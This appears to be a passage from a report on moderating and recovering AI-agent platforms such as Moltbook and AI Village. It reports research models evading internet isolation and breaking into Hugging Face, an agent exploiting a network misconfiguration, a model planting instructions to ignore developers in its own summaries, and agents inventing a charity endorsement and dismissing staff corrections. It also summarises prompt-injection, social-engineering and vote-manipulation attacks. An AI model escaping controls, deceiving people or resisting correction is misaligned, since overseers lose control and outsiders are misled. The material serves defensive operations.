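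## Moderating what the agents post

A forum for agents needs the same rules, filters, bans and appeals that forums for people have long used. Within days of Moltbook's launch, Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* called the site a "content moderation speedrun" because it already had spam, manipulation by cryptocurrency promoters, and trouble establishing who was posting. But some of the usual methods work less well when the author is an agent.

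The time it takes to write limits how much one troublemaker can post, but agents remove most of that limit. According to *When Agents Talk*, 4,999 posts with the same slogan appeared on Moltbook in a single minute on 31 January 2026. The two accounts involved, which one person probably controlled, published 7,179 posts in two campaigns that day. That equals about 17% of all the posts the study classed as harmful over 17 days.

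Bans also deter less than they do on a human forum, where a banned person loses a reputation and perhaps some friends. An agent's owner may lose only a login that a program can replace in seconds, and a connected agent keeps running on the owner's machine after the ban.

The biggest difference is that friendly text can be dangerous. One Moltbook post offered all AI agents free access to Claude Opus 4.5 as a gift. An agent that accepted would have sent its requests through a stranger's server, which could read every prompt and alter every answer. A filter that looks for insults or threats would let this post through. Even a warning can do harm, because an agent that quotes a hostile instruction to alert others also exposes them to it.

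### Writing the rules

Content rules cover the text of posts, while conduct rules cover what accounts do. Conduct rules, such as a maximum number of posts per hour or one vote per agent on each post, are easier to enforce because software can check them without understanding any text.

Content rules must cover instructions, but banning them all would remove much of what makes an agent forum useful. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) found language that might prompt action in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. They counted any post containing at least one word or phrase from a list that includes "use", "should" and "how to", so most of these posts were probably ordinary advice. It is better to forbid specific requests: to run a command, install a skill, change an instruction file, reveal a key, send model traffic through another server, or vote for something. The operator could allow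 code in separate communities that owners choose to let their agents join.

The operator needs one version of the rules for owners and another for the agents' instructions. Moltbook shows how much the agents' version can matter. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi et al.) compares activity on the site before and after several changes to its rules.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
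| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect across the site |
| 8 February | At most 3 posts and 20 comments in an agent's first 24 hours | New agents' average first-day actions fell from 33 to 4 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, but their share of its posts only fell from 40.5% to 35.7% |
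| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following other agents | Daily posts rose by 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |

These comparisons are rough because a lot else was changing at the time. Comments collapsed across the whole site in the days around the 8 February change, and the new limits may explain only part of the drop. New agents still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, which is above the supposed maximum and suggests that the software didn't fully enforce it.

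The maths puzzle was a poor defence against spam because language models can solve it. It may keep out people and simple scripts, but not an agent whose owner wants it to advertise a token. In the week after the site introduced the puzzle, cryptocurrency's share of the main community rose from 15.1% to 53.1%. The looser rules on following may also have contributed to the rise.

The evidence from Zerhoudi and colleagues only partly supports their conclusion that hard limits work and soft guidance doesn't. The cryptocurrency ban, as the paper documents it, was a sentence in the agents' instructions. The March redesign that halved daily posts also relied on written guidance, which told agents not to post just because some time had passed. Another new instruction told agents to upvote anything they enjoyed, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. Written rules can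 therefore change what agents do by default, but software has to enforce any rule that an owner has a reason to break.

### Detecting hostile posts

Estimates of how much of Moltbook was hostile depend heavily on the definition.

| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Posts and comments that matched patterns for seven types of attack | 3.3% |
| *When Agents Talk* | Posts that a language model judged toxic, manipulative or malicious | 18.3%, including 1.5% malicious |
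| *Form Without Function* | Posts and comments that most resembled labelled examples of the same three kinds | 27.6%, including 7.2% malicious |

The 18.3% in the table is unrelated to Manik and Wang's 18.4%, which counts possible instructions whether or not they are harmful. Most of the 18.3% is manipulative rhetoric, such as flattery or appeals to fear, and human reviewers disagreed with the model most often in this category. The malicious posts matter more to an operator. They included scams, attempts to steal keys, and commands that would give a stranger control of the owner's computer. They also appeared in ordinary discussions about tools and trading, so an operator can't find them by watching a few bad communities.

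Zhang and colleagues give the most detail on types of attack. They found 15,915 attacks in nine days of posts and comments, which they round up to about 4% of the content. "API injection" made up 61.5% of these, social engineering 31.9%, and prompt injection only 3.7%. Social engineering works by persuasion, as in the post "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", which used the language of liberation to encourage agents to question their safety guidelines.

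An operator can learn only so much from these shares because the detector looked for set patterns in the text. Pattern matching can miss an attack that is worded unusually, and it can flag a post that quotes an attack to warn about it. The categories are also loose. The paper's example of prompt injection is a post that exposed a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and included code to exploit it. That post is dangerous to leave up, but it isn't an attempt to insert an instruction into an agent's prompt.

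Attack posts had an average score of 309.3, about six times the 51.3 of normal posts, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the site's ranking amplified hostile content. But two posts could account for the entire difference. The paper's averages imply that the detector flagged roughly 5,600 posts as attacks, and the two highest-scoring posts had 730,000 points each. If the detector flagged both, each would raise the average for attack posts by about 130.

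Those points may not reflect what agents thought of the posts either. The published code sent 50 votes at once so that the system would count them before it detected the repeats. *Form Without Function* covers the same weeks, and no post in its data has more than 7,858 upvotes. Moltbook may have corrected the totals by then, or the researchers' program may have missed the top posts. In either case, the sixfold gap is weak evidence that agents prefer hostile content.

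Zhang and colleagues also sorted the replies to attack posts. They classed 7.5% as defensive, such as warnings, 4.9% as compliant, and 17.0% as philosophical discussion, which leaves about 70% neutral. They argue that training models to be thoughtful makes them treat attacks as interesting ideas. That may be true, but an agent can discuss a manifesto about freedom without obeying it. A compliant reply doesn't prove that the agent did anything, and these figures leave out any agent that ran a command without replying. Many comments also had little to do with the post above them, so some of the replies probably weren't reactions to the attack.

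### How often a filter is right

Filters have the same problem with false alarms as the AI reviewers described earlier. If 4% of the 53,700 items posted in a day were hostile, a filter that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would find about 1,930 hostile items and miss about 215. It would also flag about 2,580 harmless ones, so fewer than half of its flags would be right.

In general, if a share *p* of items are hostile, and the filter catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of flags that are right is

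*R* = *p* × *c* / (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The table keeps *c* at 90%. The lower value of *p* is close to the share of malicious posts in *When Agents Talk*.

| Hostile items (*p*) | Harmless items flagged (*f*) | Hostile items found | Hostile items missed | Harmless items flagged per day | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | 1,933 | 215 | 2,578 | 43% |
| 4% | 1% | 1,933 | 215 | 516 | 79% |
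| 1.5% | 5% | 725 | 81 | 2,645 | 22% |
| 1.5% | 1% | 725 | 81 | 529 | 58% |

Reducing false alarms makes a large difference, but a narrower definition of "hostile" makes the flags less reliable unless the filter also improves. The 215 misses also matter because a single missed instruction may reach thousands of agents, though a missed insult does little damage.

A second filter can help decide which posts to remove automatically. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, both would flag 1,740 of the hostile items and only 129 of the harmless ones, so 93% of the joint flags would be right. People would review the first filter's other flags, about 2,640 a day, which would take about 22 hours in total at 30 seconds per flag. But two language models often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. The operator should measure the gain on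 posts that people have already labelled.

### Limiting reach and removing posts

When one filter flags a post, the system should hold it before other agents see it rather than delete it, so that a mistaken flag only delays the post.

An operator of an agent forum could also withhold a suspicious post from the interface that agents use but leave it on a web page for people, with a warning. Some agents have browsers, so this page should require a login that agents don't have.

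Moving posts with hidden instructions to a restricted archive would ease a conflict between safety and research. Zhang and colleagues describe a post with hidden text that asked agents to reply with "PINEAPPLE" and their username. The replies would show researchers how many agents obey hidden instructions, but they would also give an attacker a list of easy targets. Deleting such posts destroys evidence, while leaving them up tests every agent on the forum without its owner's consent. Archiving them would preserve the evidence and end the test.

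Some material shouldn't stay visible even to people. The operator should immediately remove working keys, private information, links to live malware and anything the law requires it to take down. It should then search for copies and quotations, because other agents may have repeated the text.

Otherwise, how strict to be depends on what the agents can damage. In a sealed simulation with no outside owners, researchers can leave almost everything in place, since bad behaviour may be what they want to study. On a forum whose readers include agents with access to private email, a strict rule on posts containing instructions is worth some lost data. An operator could reasonably keep menacing posts but leave them out of the ranking. For example, "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE" drew 2,966 comments on Moltbook, and although it is unpleasant, outsiders can learn something from it about how agents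 respond to such ideas.

### Acting against agents and their owners

Removing posts one by one is slow if the same accounts keep producing them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that ten accounts wrote 20.5% of the toxic, manipulative and malicious items in their data. The worst account wrote 22,447 of them, many nearly identical. Suspending it early would have saved far more work than a better filter. But some abuse is spread across more accounts. *When Agents Talk* found 112 accounts behind one group of cryptocurrency scam links, and only two behind a slightly larger group of misinformation posts.

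*Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli, 2026) describes a moderation system in which one component judges posts and another judges users' reports. If each separately lowers an account's trust score, the account can lose points twice for the same post. A third component should therefore combine the evidence first, and a fourth should consider the account's history before restricting or banning it. Flandre and colleagues tested software that finds mistakes in such designs, not a system running on a real platform.

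A sensible sequence is to warn the owner and lower the agent's posting limit, then suspend the agent, then ban it. If an agent is spreading malware, the operator can suspend it immediately. As with other removals, the suspension should cover the owner's other agents only if the owner is at fault.

The operator may not know which agents share an owner. *Form Without Function* found that 99.99% of the X accounts linked to Moltbook agents had only one agent, and concludes that there were no bot farms. But 98.8% of those X accounts still had the default picture, and their median number of followers was zero. Many could be throwaway accounts that people created to register one more agent. If so, a ban based on an X account would remove only one of its owner's agents.

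### Hearing appeals

With thousands of wrong flags a day, appeals are part of the normal workload. If owners appealed only one in fifty of the 2,578 wrong flags in the first example, staff would receive about 52 appeals a day, which would take almost nine hours at ten minutes each.

Agents can also write appeals with almost no effort, so the operator should accept one per decision and require the owner to submit it. The owner needs to see the post, the rule it broke, and whether software or a person made the decision. Someone who wasn't involved in the original decision should review the appeal. Staff can use every successful appeal as a labelled mistake to test the filter.

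A ban must not block the appeal against it. Flandre and colleagues give the example of a site where users appeal by writing on a page, but banned users can't write on any page. An agent forum could easily make the same mistake by cancelling the only key that lets an owner contact the staff. Appeals should go through the owner's own login or a confirmed email address.

### Moltbook's AI moderator

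Moltbook at first gave much of the moderation to an AI. Euronews (2026) reports that Matt Schlicht handed control of the site to his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, which was to make announcements, welcome new agents and moderate the conversation. Schlicht told NBC News, "I have no idea what he's doing," according to Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it’s worrying experts*.

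Moltbook doesn't appear to have published this moderator's instructions, decisions or error rate, so it isn't clear how much moderating the moderator did or when people stepped in. The site deleted most of the token spam from early February, but its labelling was patchy. In the 40 days that *Form Without Function* covers, 131,657 posts carried a spam label. About 533,000 posts in the main community alone were automated messages for minting tokens, so at most a quarter of these were labelled, even though they followed a fixed format that a simple text search could have found.

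An AI moderator also has to read every hostile post, which makes it an obvious target for prompt injection. If it can ban agents or publish announcements, someone who tricks it gains those powers. It would be safer to use a model that can only return a label, such as "scam" or "harmless", and have ordinary software act on it. An attacker could still get a bad post through, but couldn't make the moderator do anything else.

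### Moderation by the agents themselves

Agents could help with moderation, since they read far more than staff can, but studies disagree about whether they already do. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined how communities unrelated to cryptocurrency reacted to the token spam. It found 886 posts about the spam, of which 305 were complaints, such as one that every other post was spam. Among the communities that discussed the spam, complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 that had received it and 30 of the 60 that had not.

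Manik and Wang found that posts that may have contained instructions drew a larger share of cautionary replies than other posts. They identified these replies by words such as "unsafe" and "risky", which are likely to appear in any discussion of running software. Overall, agreement was more common than caution, and they didn't check whether any agent followed the instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, reported no evidence that agents enforced norms. Downvotes on posts came to 0.6% of upvotes, and the ten accounts with the most harmful content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

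These findings are compatible if agents sometimes object in words but rarely use the tools that would reduce a post's reach. Even objections were rare. Feng and colleagues counted about one complaint for every 2,000 of the almost 600,000 token posts in their dataset. A complaint also doesn't remove the post, and on a busy forum other agents may never see the complaint.

The operator can make better use of these objections by giving agents a way to report a post and including it in their check-in instructions. Reports should only send a post for review, because if enough reports could delete it automatically, someone with a hundred agents could get anyone's posts deleted. Counting only one report per owner would help, as would giving less weight to reports from agents whose past reports were mostly wrong.

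The operator still has to make the final decision, because only it has the full records and can enforce a ban. But a small team can't read everything, and a company that benefits from attention has some reason to keep its most alarming posts visible. Publishing the number of removals, the reasons for them and the results of appeals would let outsiders check for this.

### Ranking and votes

Most agents read only a small part of a large forum, so the ranking determines which instructions they see. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) points out that a platform's mechanisms also attach signals of authority and endorsement to what agents see. A hostile post at the top of the page gets more readers and looks more trustworthy. Preventing people from buying or faking a high rank is therefore a large part of moderation, alongside removing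 bad posts.

On Moltbook, where 1% of accounts received nearly all the upvotes, a high score was a weak sign of quality. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the account with the most karma, Moltbook's measure of reputation, had about 235,000 points but only four posts. Some human forums give moderating powers to accounts with high karma. On Moltbook, the same rule would have given those powers to accounts that may not have earned their karma.

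Manipulated votes may also affect how much agents post. Feng and colleagues found that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post than before it. They see this as a response to reward, but agents whose most upvoted post came early would show the same pattern even if upvotes had no effect. If the effect is real, fake upvotes both promote a bad post and encourage its author to write more.

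The standard fix for the voting flaw is to have the database refuse a second vote from the same agent on the same post, even if both requests arrive at the same moment. The operator can then count no more than one vote per owner and ignore votes from agents that joined in the past few days. It can also fill part of each agent's feed with randomly chosen posts that have passed the filter, which limits how many agents a manipulated post can reach. New posts with links or commands should wait longer before they can rise in the ranking, however many votes they get.

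## Stopping, correcting and restoring the platform after a failure

Removing posts and suspending accounts deals with most trouble on an agent platform. Staff need to do more when harm continues despite those measures, or when nobody knows its source. The steps, in order, are to recognise the failure, stop only as much of the platform as necessary to end the harm, save the records, repair the damage, restart in stages, and notify people and publish a report of what happened. Some legal deadlines start as soon as the operator learns of the failure, so someone should draft the notices while others work on the repair.

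### Recognising a failure

The first sign of a security failure can look like a technical fault. In July 2026, research models at OpenAI got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the timeline. The models had been leaving files in an internal service for software packages, which let agents exchange messages even though OpenAI meant to keep them apart. On 4 July the service became unstable and went down, and the next day OpenAI began treating the outage as a security incident.

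An agent can keep running long after an alert. On 20 September, another OpenAI research agent exploited a network misconfiguration to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. The operator should decide in advance which alerts stop an agent automatically, and who can stop one at night without asking for approval.

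### Choosing what to stop

| What staff stop | Effect on hosted agents | Effect on connected agents | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | The server doesn't carry it out | The forum refuses the post, but the agent can publish it elsewhere | The problem is a single message or purchase |
| One agent | The server stops prompting the model | The agent loses its account but keeps running | The fault lies in one agent's memory or model |
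| One owner's agents | All of them stop | All the accounts that staff can link to the owner close | The owner is causing the harm |
| One tool | No agent can use it | Agents lose a forum feature, such as private messages | Many agents misuse the same route |
| The whole platform | Every agent stops | The site goes offline, but the agents keep running | Staff can't find the source, or an intruder controls the server |

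The smallest sufficient stop is the first one in this table that would end the harm even if staff are wrong about the details. If they can't tell which stop that is, they should stop more than seems necessary and then release whatever proves unaffected. In the July incident, stopping a single agent would have left the others with the same shared service, so shutting off the service was better.

Pausing agents often causes little disruption. AI Village now runs from nine to five on weekdays, so its agents are already idle for 128 of the 168 hours in a week. In a simulated economy like Aivilization, an operator who stops one agent should also freeze its needs or pause the whole world. Otherwise, the agent could go hungry while prices change.

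A hosted agent can't choose another action unless the operator's server sends its model a new prompt. But a program the agent has already started may keep running without the model. AI Village's agents can install software on their own computers, and Binksmith says they also have a token for publishing websites with databases. Stopping AI Village completely would mean cutting off the models, freezing the computers, cancelling the token and taking down any harmful sites.

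The operator can't control a connected agent's model, memory or tools. It can cancel the agent's key, contact the owner, and report the agent to the model developer or to other sites the agent uses. The operator can also ask agents to stop by putting a notice in the file they fetch when they check in. But the notice can take up to one check-in interval to reach them, and a hijacked agent may ignore it.

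The proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the US would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Throttling, which means slowing a model down, would also suit an agent platform when staff suspect a problem but haven't confirmed it.

### How fast a stop can work

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, provides a benchmark for halting agents. It covers a system that the company describes separately in OpenAI's *Control Room*, which stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

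1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of the job to stop.
2. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software caches recent permissions instead of checking with Control Room every time. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room is working again. The stop works even if researchers haven't built an off switch into their programs.

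Control Room governs OpenAI's internal research, and the company shuts down its public services separately. But the operator of a hosted platform could copy the design by putting a permission check between its agents and their models. If someone had been watching, stopping the agent within 35 seconds would have been fast enough to prevent the email to Rob Pike, which went out about six minutes after the agent reported having the address. It would often be too slow to prevent the first reply to a hostile post on Moltbook. But 35 seconds is less than half a percent of the two-and-a-half-hour delay in September, so most operators would gain more from faster decisions than from a faster switch.

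### Saving the records

Before repairing anything, staff should copy the memory of every agent that may have been exposed to the problem, along with its recent prompts, its running programs and any documents it shares with others. An agent that keeps running may rewrite its memory file and destroy the evidence. Staff should store the copies where agents can't search, because the agents could otherwise pick up the same false information again.

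### Why false memories survive a restart

Restarting an agent's software doesn't change its memory file, so any false claims in it return with the next prompt. Three cases from AI Village show how hard such errors are to correct.

In the first case, agents invented a document and spent a day looking for it. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents treated the correction as gaslighting. Kozobarich points out that their logs proved only that they had searched. One agent later wrote in a history of the Village that the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". The history gave later agents a reason to reject corrections from staff.

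The second case is the vote against Claude Code, which the agents upheld even after staff confirmed that a technical fault had caused the behaviour they found suspicious. AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which every agent secretly rolled a die each day, and those that rolled a one had to sneak references to eggs into a computer game the group was building. A vote removed an agent only for that day, so there was probably little left to reverse by the time staff explained the fault. The false accusation in another agent's memory could last longer. Technical trouble also counted against GPT-5, which was never a saboteur. The group voted it out unanimously after DeepSeek found the word "EGG" in the blank spaces of GPT-5's code.

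In the third case, described by Tekofsky, two Claude agents each asked the charity Heifer International to use their benefits tool, and each was refused. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and told the other agents that this validated the tool. Over dozens of emails, the claim grew from Heifer finding the tool "valuable" to a senior director having tested it, and then to the charity deploying it around the world. One email gave a figure of more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. Opus 4.1 repeated the endorsement even though its memory contained its own refusal from Heifer alongside Sonnet's claim of "social proof".

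### Correcting the agents

The Heifer case shows that adding the truth to an agent's memory isn't enough if the false claim stays there too. Staff have to remove the claim or mark it as false wherever an agent might read it again. Here that would have included several agents' memories, the group chat, shared documents and sent emails. Staff would also have had to deal with AI Village's search tool, because it could return the claim from an old transcript to an agent whose memory they had already corrected.

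Staff should search every agent's memory, not just the one where they noticed the problem. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased model that wrote instructions into the summaries it kept of its own work, including some to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. A search for exact words would miss many copies of a claim like the Heifer one, whose wording kept changing. An AI reviewer can look for statements with the same meaning, and staff can check what it finds.

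Agents also need a way to tell that a correction is authoritative. During the egg game, Sonnet 4.5 said in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the time-stamped logs, but the group came to doubt them, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised. If staff post a correction as an ordinary chat message, the agents can dispute it in the same way.

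The better place for the correction is the part of the prompt that only staff can write, where AI Village's staff already add extra instructions for particular models. A correction in the agent's own memory could disappear when the agent shortens the file. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each time, its chance of surviving seven rounds would be about 48% (0.9⁷).

The correction should say what was false, what is true, and which records show this. For example, it could say, "Heifer International declined to use the tool. It has not tested or endorsed it. Ignore any earlier statement that it did." If a false claim could harm an outsider, such as this charity, software should also hold any message that mentions that outsider until staff have read it.

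Staff can be mistaken, and an agent that obeys anything labelled as a staff message is easy to trick. The risk of trickery is another reason to send staff messages through a channel that neither agents nor outsiders can write to. Agreement among the agents is a poor substitute for such a channel. In *Agents of Chaos*, a study Kozobarich cites, two agents relied on the same possibly compromised sign of someone's identity and took their agreement as confirmation, though they happened to reach the right conclusion.

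On a platform for connected agents, the operator can label the original post and publish the correction in the check-in file, but only owners can correct their agents' memories. The operator should therefore send owners the false claim as well as the true one, so they know what to search for.

### Checking that a repair lasts

AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes an attempt to correct Gemini 2.5 Pro, an agent that had run for over 1,427 hours and had published a manifesto claiming "irrefutable proof" that a hostile intelligence was sabotaging it. The problems it blamed on sabotage were mostly its own misclicks. The staff asked the other agents to help Gemini over the group chat, and let them take over its computer if Gemini asked.

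Some agents told Gemini 2.5 Pro that the adversary was imaginary, and one suggested playing a game instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro took over Gemini 2.5 Pro's computer without being asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed dismantling its firewall, but other agents urged it not to. After nine minutes, it concluded that everything worked. The correction was in its memory at the end of the day and a week later.

Gemini started pursuing the Village's goals again but was no better at them. It now blamed its misclicks on software bugs instead of an enemy. The correction removed one false explanation without fixing the problem that had produced it. Staff had intervened once before, repairing Gemini's computer and talking to it, but the trouble came back. A week is too short to tell whether the second attempt worked better, and there was no other agent to compare it with.

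The repair session was also risky because the agent had access to its own firewall while it held a false belief about an attacker. An operator that tries this should remove any tools the agent doesn't need for the conversation and check what the agent does afterwards, since Opus 4.1 kept a correct statement in its memory and still acted on the false one.

### Rolling back

Rolling back means restoring an earlier copy of an agent's memory or of the whole platform. It is quick, and useful if an intruder has changed so much that staff can't find every edit. But it also removes everything legitimate added since the copy was made, such as owners' instructions, conversations and work. For example, rolling Moltbook back by one day on 9 February would have removed roughly 6,300 posts that the platform kept after its later deletions.

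Restoring one agent can also create new mistakes. If staff had returned Sonnet 4.5 to its memory from before Heifer replied, the agent would have lost the false endorsement, but it would also have forgotten the refusal and might have emailed the charity again. In a simulated economy, an agent that gets back goods it has sold would keep the money too, unless staff also reversed the sale. A rollback also can't recall an email or cancel a delivery of T-shirts.

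On a forum for connected agents, the operator can restore the posts to an earlier state but not the agents' memories. Agents may then remember posts that no longer exist. This resembles the case of the invented document, except that here the agents' memories would be accurate. The operator should publish a list of the posts it removed and tell agents that those posts were real.

Correcting particular entries makes more sense when staff know what is false. Rollback suits cases where they know when the trouble started but not everything it changed. Either way, the operator should keep the records it saved earlier so that it can recover anything it deletes by mistake.

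### Restarting in stages

OpenAI has restarted a model in stages after failures during a limited internal release. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company halted access, studied the failures, wrote new tests based on them, and changed the model's training and monitoring before allowing restricted use. OpenAI also tested the new safeguards by replaying some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company replayed only a small set of known cases, so the test is weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle new kinds of failure.

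Staff can start by running the corrected agent in a closed copy of the platform, on the task that caused the trouble. They should do this many times, because if the fault still appeared in one run out of ten, they would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Each run must also be long enough for the fault to appear, since the Village's agents often wrote several accurate emails before they began inventing claims.

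After that, the operator can restart the agents as a group without outside contact, then restore their tools one at a time, ending with the tool involved in the failure. TechSpot describes a similar approach at OpenAI in August, when some research that let models run code or use the internet resumed under tighter controls. Much of the work involving the company's newest model stayed suspended until it met requirements such as reduced privileges and simulated attacks.

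### Notifying people and publishing what happened

An operator's reporting duties depend on what went wrong and on its legal role. Most AI-specific duties cover developers or high-risk systems, so they may not apply to an agent forum, even after a serious failure.

| What happened | Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach of personal data | EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organisation that decides how the data is used | 72 hours after learning of it, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
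| A high-risk AI system causes serious harm | EU AI Act, Article 73 | Usually the system's provider | Generally 15 days at most, and less for deaths |
| A critical safety failure | Illinois bill | AI developers | 72 hours |
| Content suggests a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | The hosting service | Promptly |

If a data breach is likely to put people at high risk, the GDPR also requires the organisation to tell them without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 96 and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so an operator should check the current text. Wiz reported Moltbook's missing access rules at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, so if the GDPR applied, the 72-hour deadline was 22:06 UTC on 3 February. Moltbook's fixes took about three hours, but finding out whose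 data had leaked could take much longer.

CPO Magazine reports the Illinois deadline and says the bill also requires a yearly outside audit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the legal requirements it covers depend on thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model. A platform that only uses other companies' models would probably not reach those thresholds, but it should still tell the developer if a model caused the failure.

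A serious breach may not count as an AI incident. The OECD's incident monitor labelled the Moltbook breach a "hazard" rather than an incident because nobody had reported actual harm, though the label was AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official view. An operator shouldn't use such a label to decide whether to tell people that their login keys were exposed.

Where no law sets a deadline for disclosure, the operator can set its own. OpenAI said in September that it would publish straightforward cases of model misbehaviour within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, often involving other organisations, take longer. Any employee can propose a case or appeal to senior leadership against a decision not to publish. Fried and Sabin quote OpenAI's Kai Chen as saying that no industry-wide disclosure standard exists.

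An agent platform could adopt the six-day target for a first account of what happened, who was affected, what staff stopped and what they still don't know. A member of staff should write to bystanders directly, and sooner than that. In the Heifer case, the bystanders were the people who received false claims and the charity whose name the agents misused. Another email from an agent could add to the nuisance.

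### Retiring agents and closing the platform

Correcting an agent's memory won't remove faults that come from its model's tendencies. Tekofsky found that o3 often invented names and other details as placeholders and later treated them as real. If an agent keeps producing new false entries as staff delete the old ones, the operator can change its model or retire it. When an agent is retired, staff also need to close its accounts and websites, transfer any work that others depend on, and look for its false claims in the memories of the remaining agents.

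People may care about an agent even if they have never spoken to it. One reader responded to AI Village's account of the troubled agent with "I feel for gemini 2.5 :(". A single comment is weak evidence of attachment, but explaining why an agent is leaving, publishing a record of what it did, and saying whether its memory will be kept takes little effort. The operator shouldn't promise that an archived agent can return, because the model developer may shut down the model it runs on.

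Closing the whole platform takes more preparation, since agents may have left unfinished business with outsiders. AI Village's agents have run online shops and organised events, for example. An operator should set aside enough money and staff time to do the following:

1. Announce the date, stop admitting agents, and stop agents from taking on new commitments.
2. Let owners download their agents' memories and conversations, and give them time to report problems.
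3. Fulfil or refund outstanding orders, and tell outsiders whom to contact after the closure.
4. Stop the agents, cancel their keys, and delete private data that the operator has no legal reason to keep.

The operator of a forum for connected agents should also keep the forum's web address for several years after it closes. Agents may continue checking in, and anyone who bought the expired address could publish new instructions for them. The operator should use the final version of the check-in file to tell agents and owners that the platform has closed and how to remove the scheduled check-in.

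### A drill

An operator could run this drill every three months in a closed copy of the platform. One staff member gives a test agent a false memory, for example that an invented charity has endorsed the platform, and doesn't tell colleagues which agent has it. The agents then work normally until someone notices the false memory. The times below are proposals, not legal limits or industry standards.

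| Step | Proposed target | The operator passes if |
|---|---|---|
| A person looks at the first alert | 5 minutes | That person has authority to stop agents |
| Staff decide what to stop | 10 minutes later | Their choice ends the spread without stopping unrelated work |
| The agents stop | 1 minute after the order | No model or background program keeps acting |
| Staff save the records | 1 hour, before any repairs | The copies include every affected agent's memory |
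| Staff find and correct all the copies | 1 working day | They catch reworded versions too |
| Staff draft notices | 24 hours after the first alert | The notices identify who was affected and any legal deadline |
| A limited restart begins | 2 working days | The claim doesn't return in 29 test runs |
| Staff check again | 1 week and 4 weeks later | Agents no longer repeat the claim or act on it |

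In every second drill, staff should disable the stop system to check that the agents halt when it fails. On a platform for connected agents, staff should also cancel a volunteer's key and time how long the owner takes to switch the agent off.

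## Who is responsible for what a user-created agent does

Someone may still have to pay for the damage after staff have stopped the agents and told people what happened. At AI Village that would mostly be the operator, because it owns every agent. When the public creates the agents, the owner, the operator and the model developer can each blame the others. The operator is the first to assign responsibility, because it writes the terms of service.

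### Moltbook's terms before and after Meta

Moltbook began with five short rules. AI News' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that they made agents responsible for what they posted and expected people to monitor and manage their agents. DigitalToday, relaying a Business Insider story of 16 March 2026, also reports that the old terms put responsibility for posts on the AI. Making an agent responsible has no practical effect, since nobody can sue it or collect money from it. Delaware may create exceptions, as Claims Journal (2026) reports that officials there announced a plan in July to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. The plan wouldn't cover a hobbyist's forum agent, which isn't a firm.

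Moltbook replaced these rules within days of Meta's purchase. The main clause, quoted in Gizmodo's *Amid AI Agent Boom, the Tech Industry Makes It Clear*, makes owners "solely responsible" for whatever their agents do or fail to do. According to *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, AIChief's short summary of a report in The Verge, the clause applies "whether they act autonomously or otherwise" and even if nobody intended the result. The new terms also set a minimum age of 13 and warn people not to rely on what agents write.

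The clause helps Meta in disputes with owners. Meta can remove an agent without showing that its owner meant harm, and an owner whose agent embarrasses them will find it harder to blame the site. If Meta has to compensate someone else, the clause might also help it recover the money from the owner.

The clause doesn't bind anyone who hasn't agreed to it, though. A bystander can still sue Meta, and a court would decide the case under the general law. Regulators can also enforce the operator's statutory duties.

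The clause has limits even between Meta and owners. Linking an agent to a person was optional in Moltbook's early weeks, so some owners may never have accepted any terms. A 13-year-old owner can usually cancel the contract. If an intruder posts under an agent's name because the operator left its database open, as Moltbook did in January, a court may not accept that the post was the agent's action.

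### How platform law treats user-created agents

#### United Kingdom

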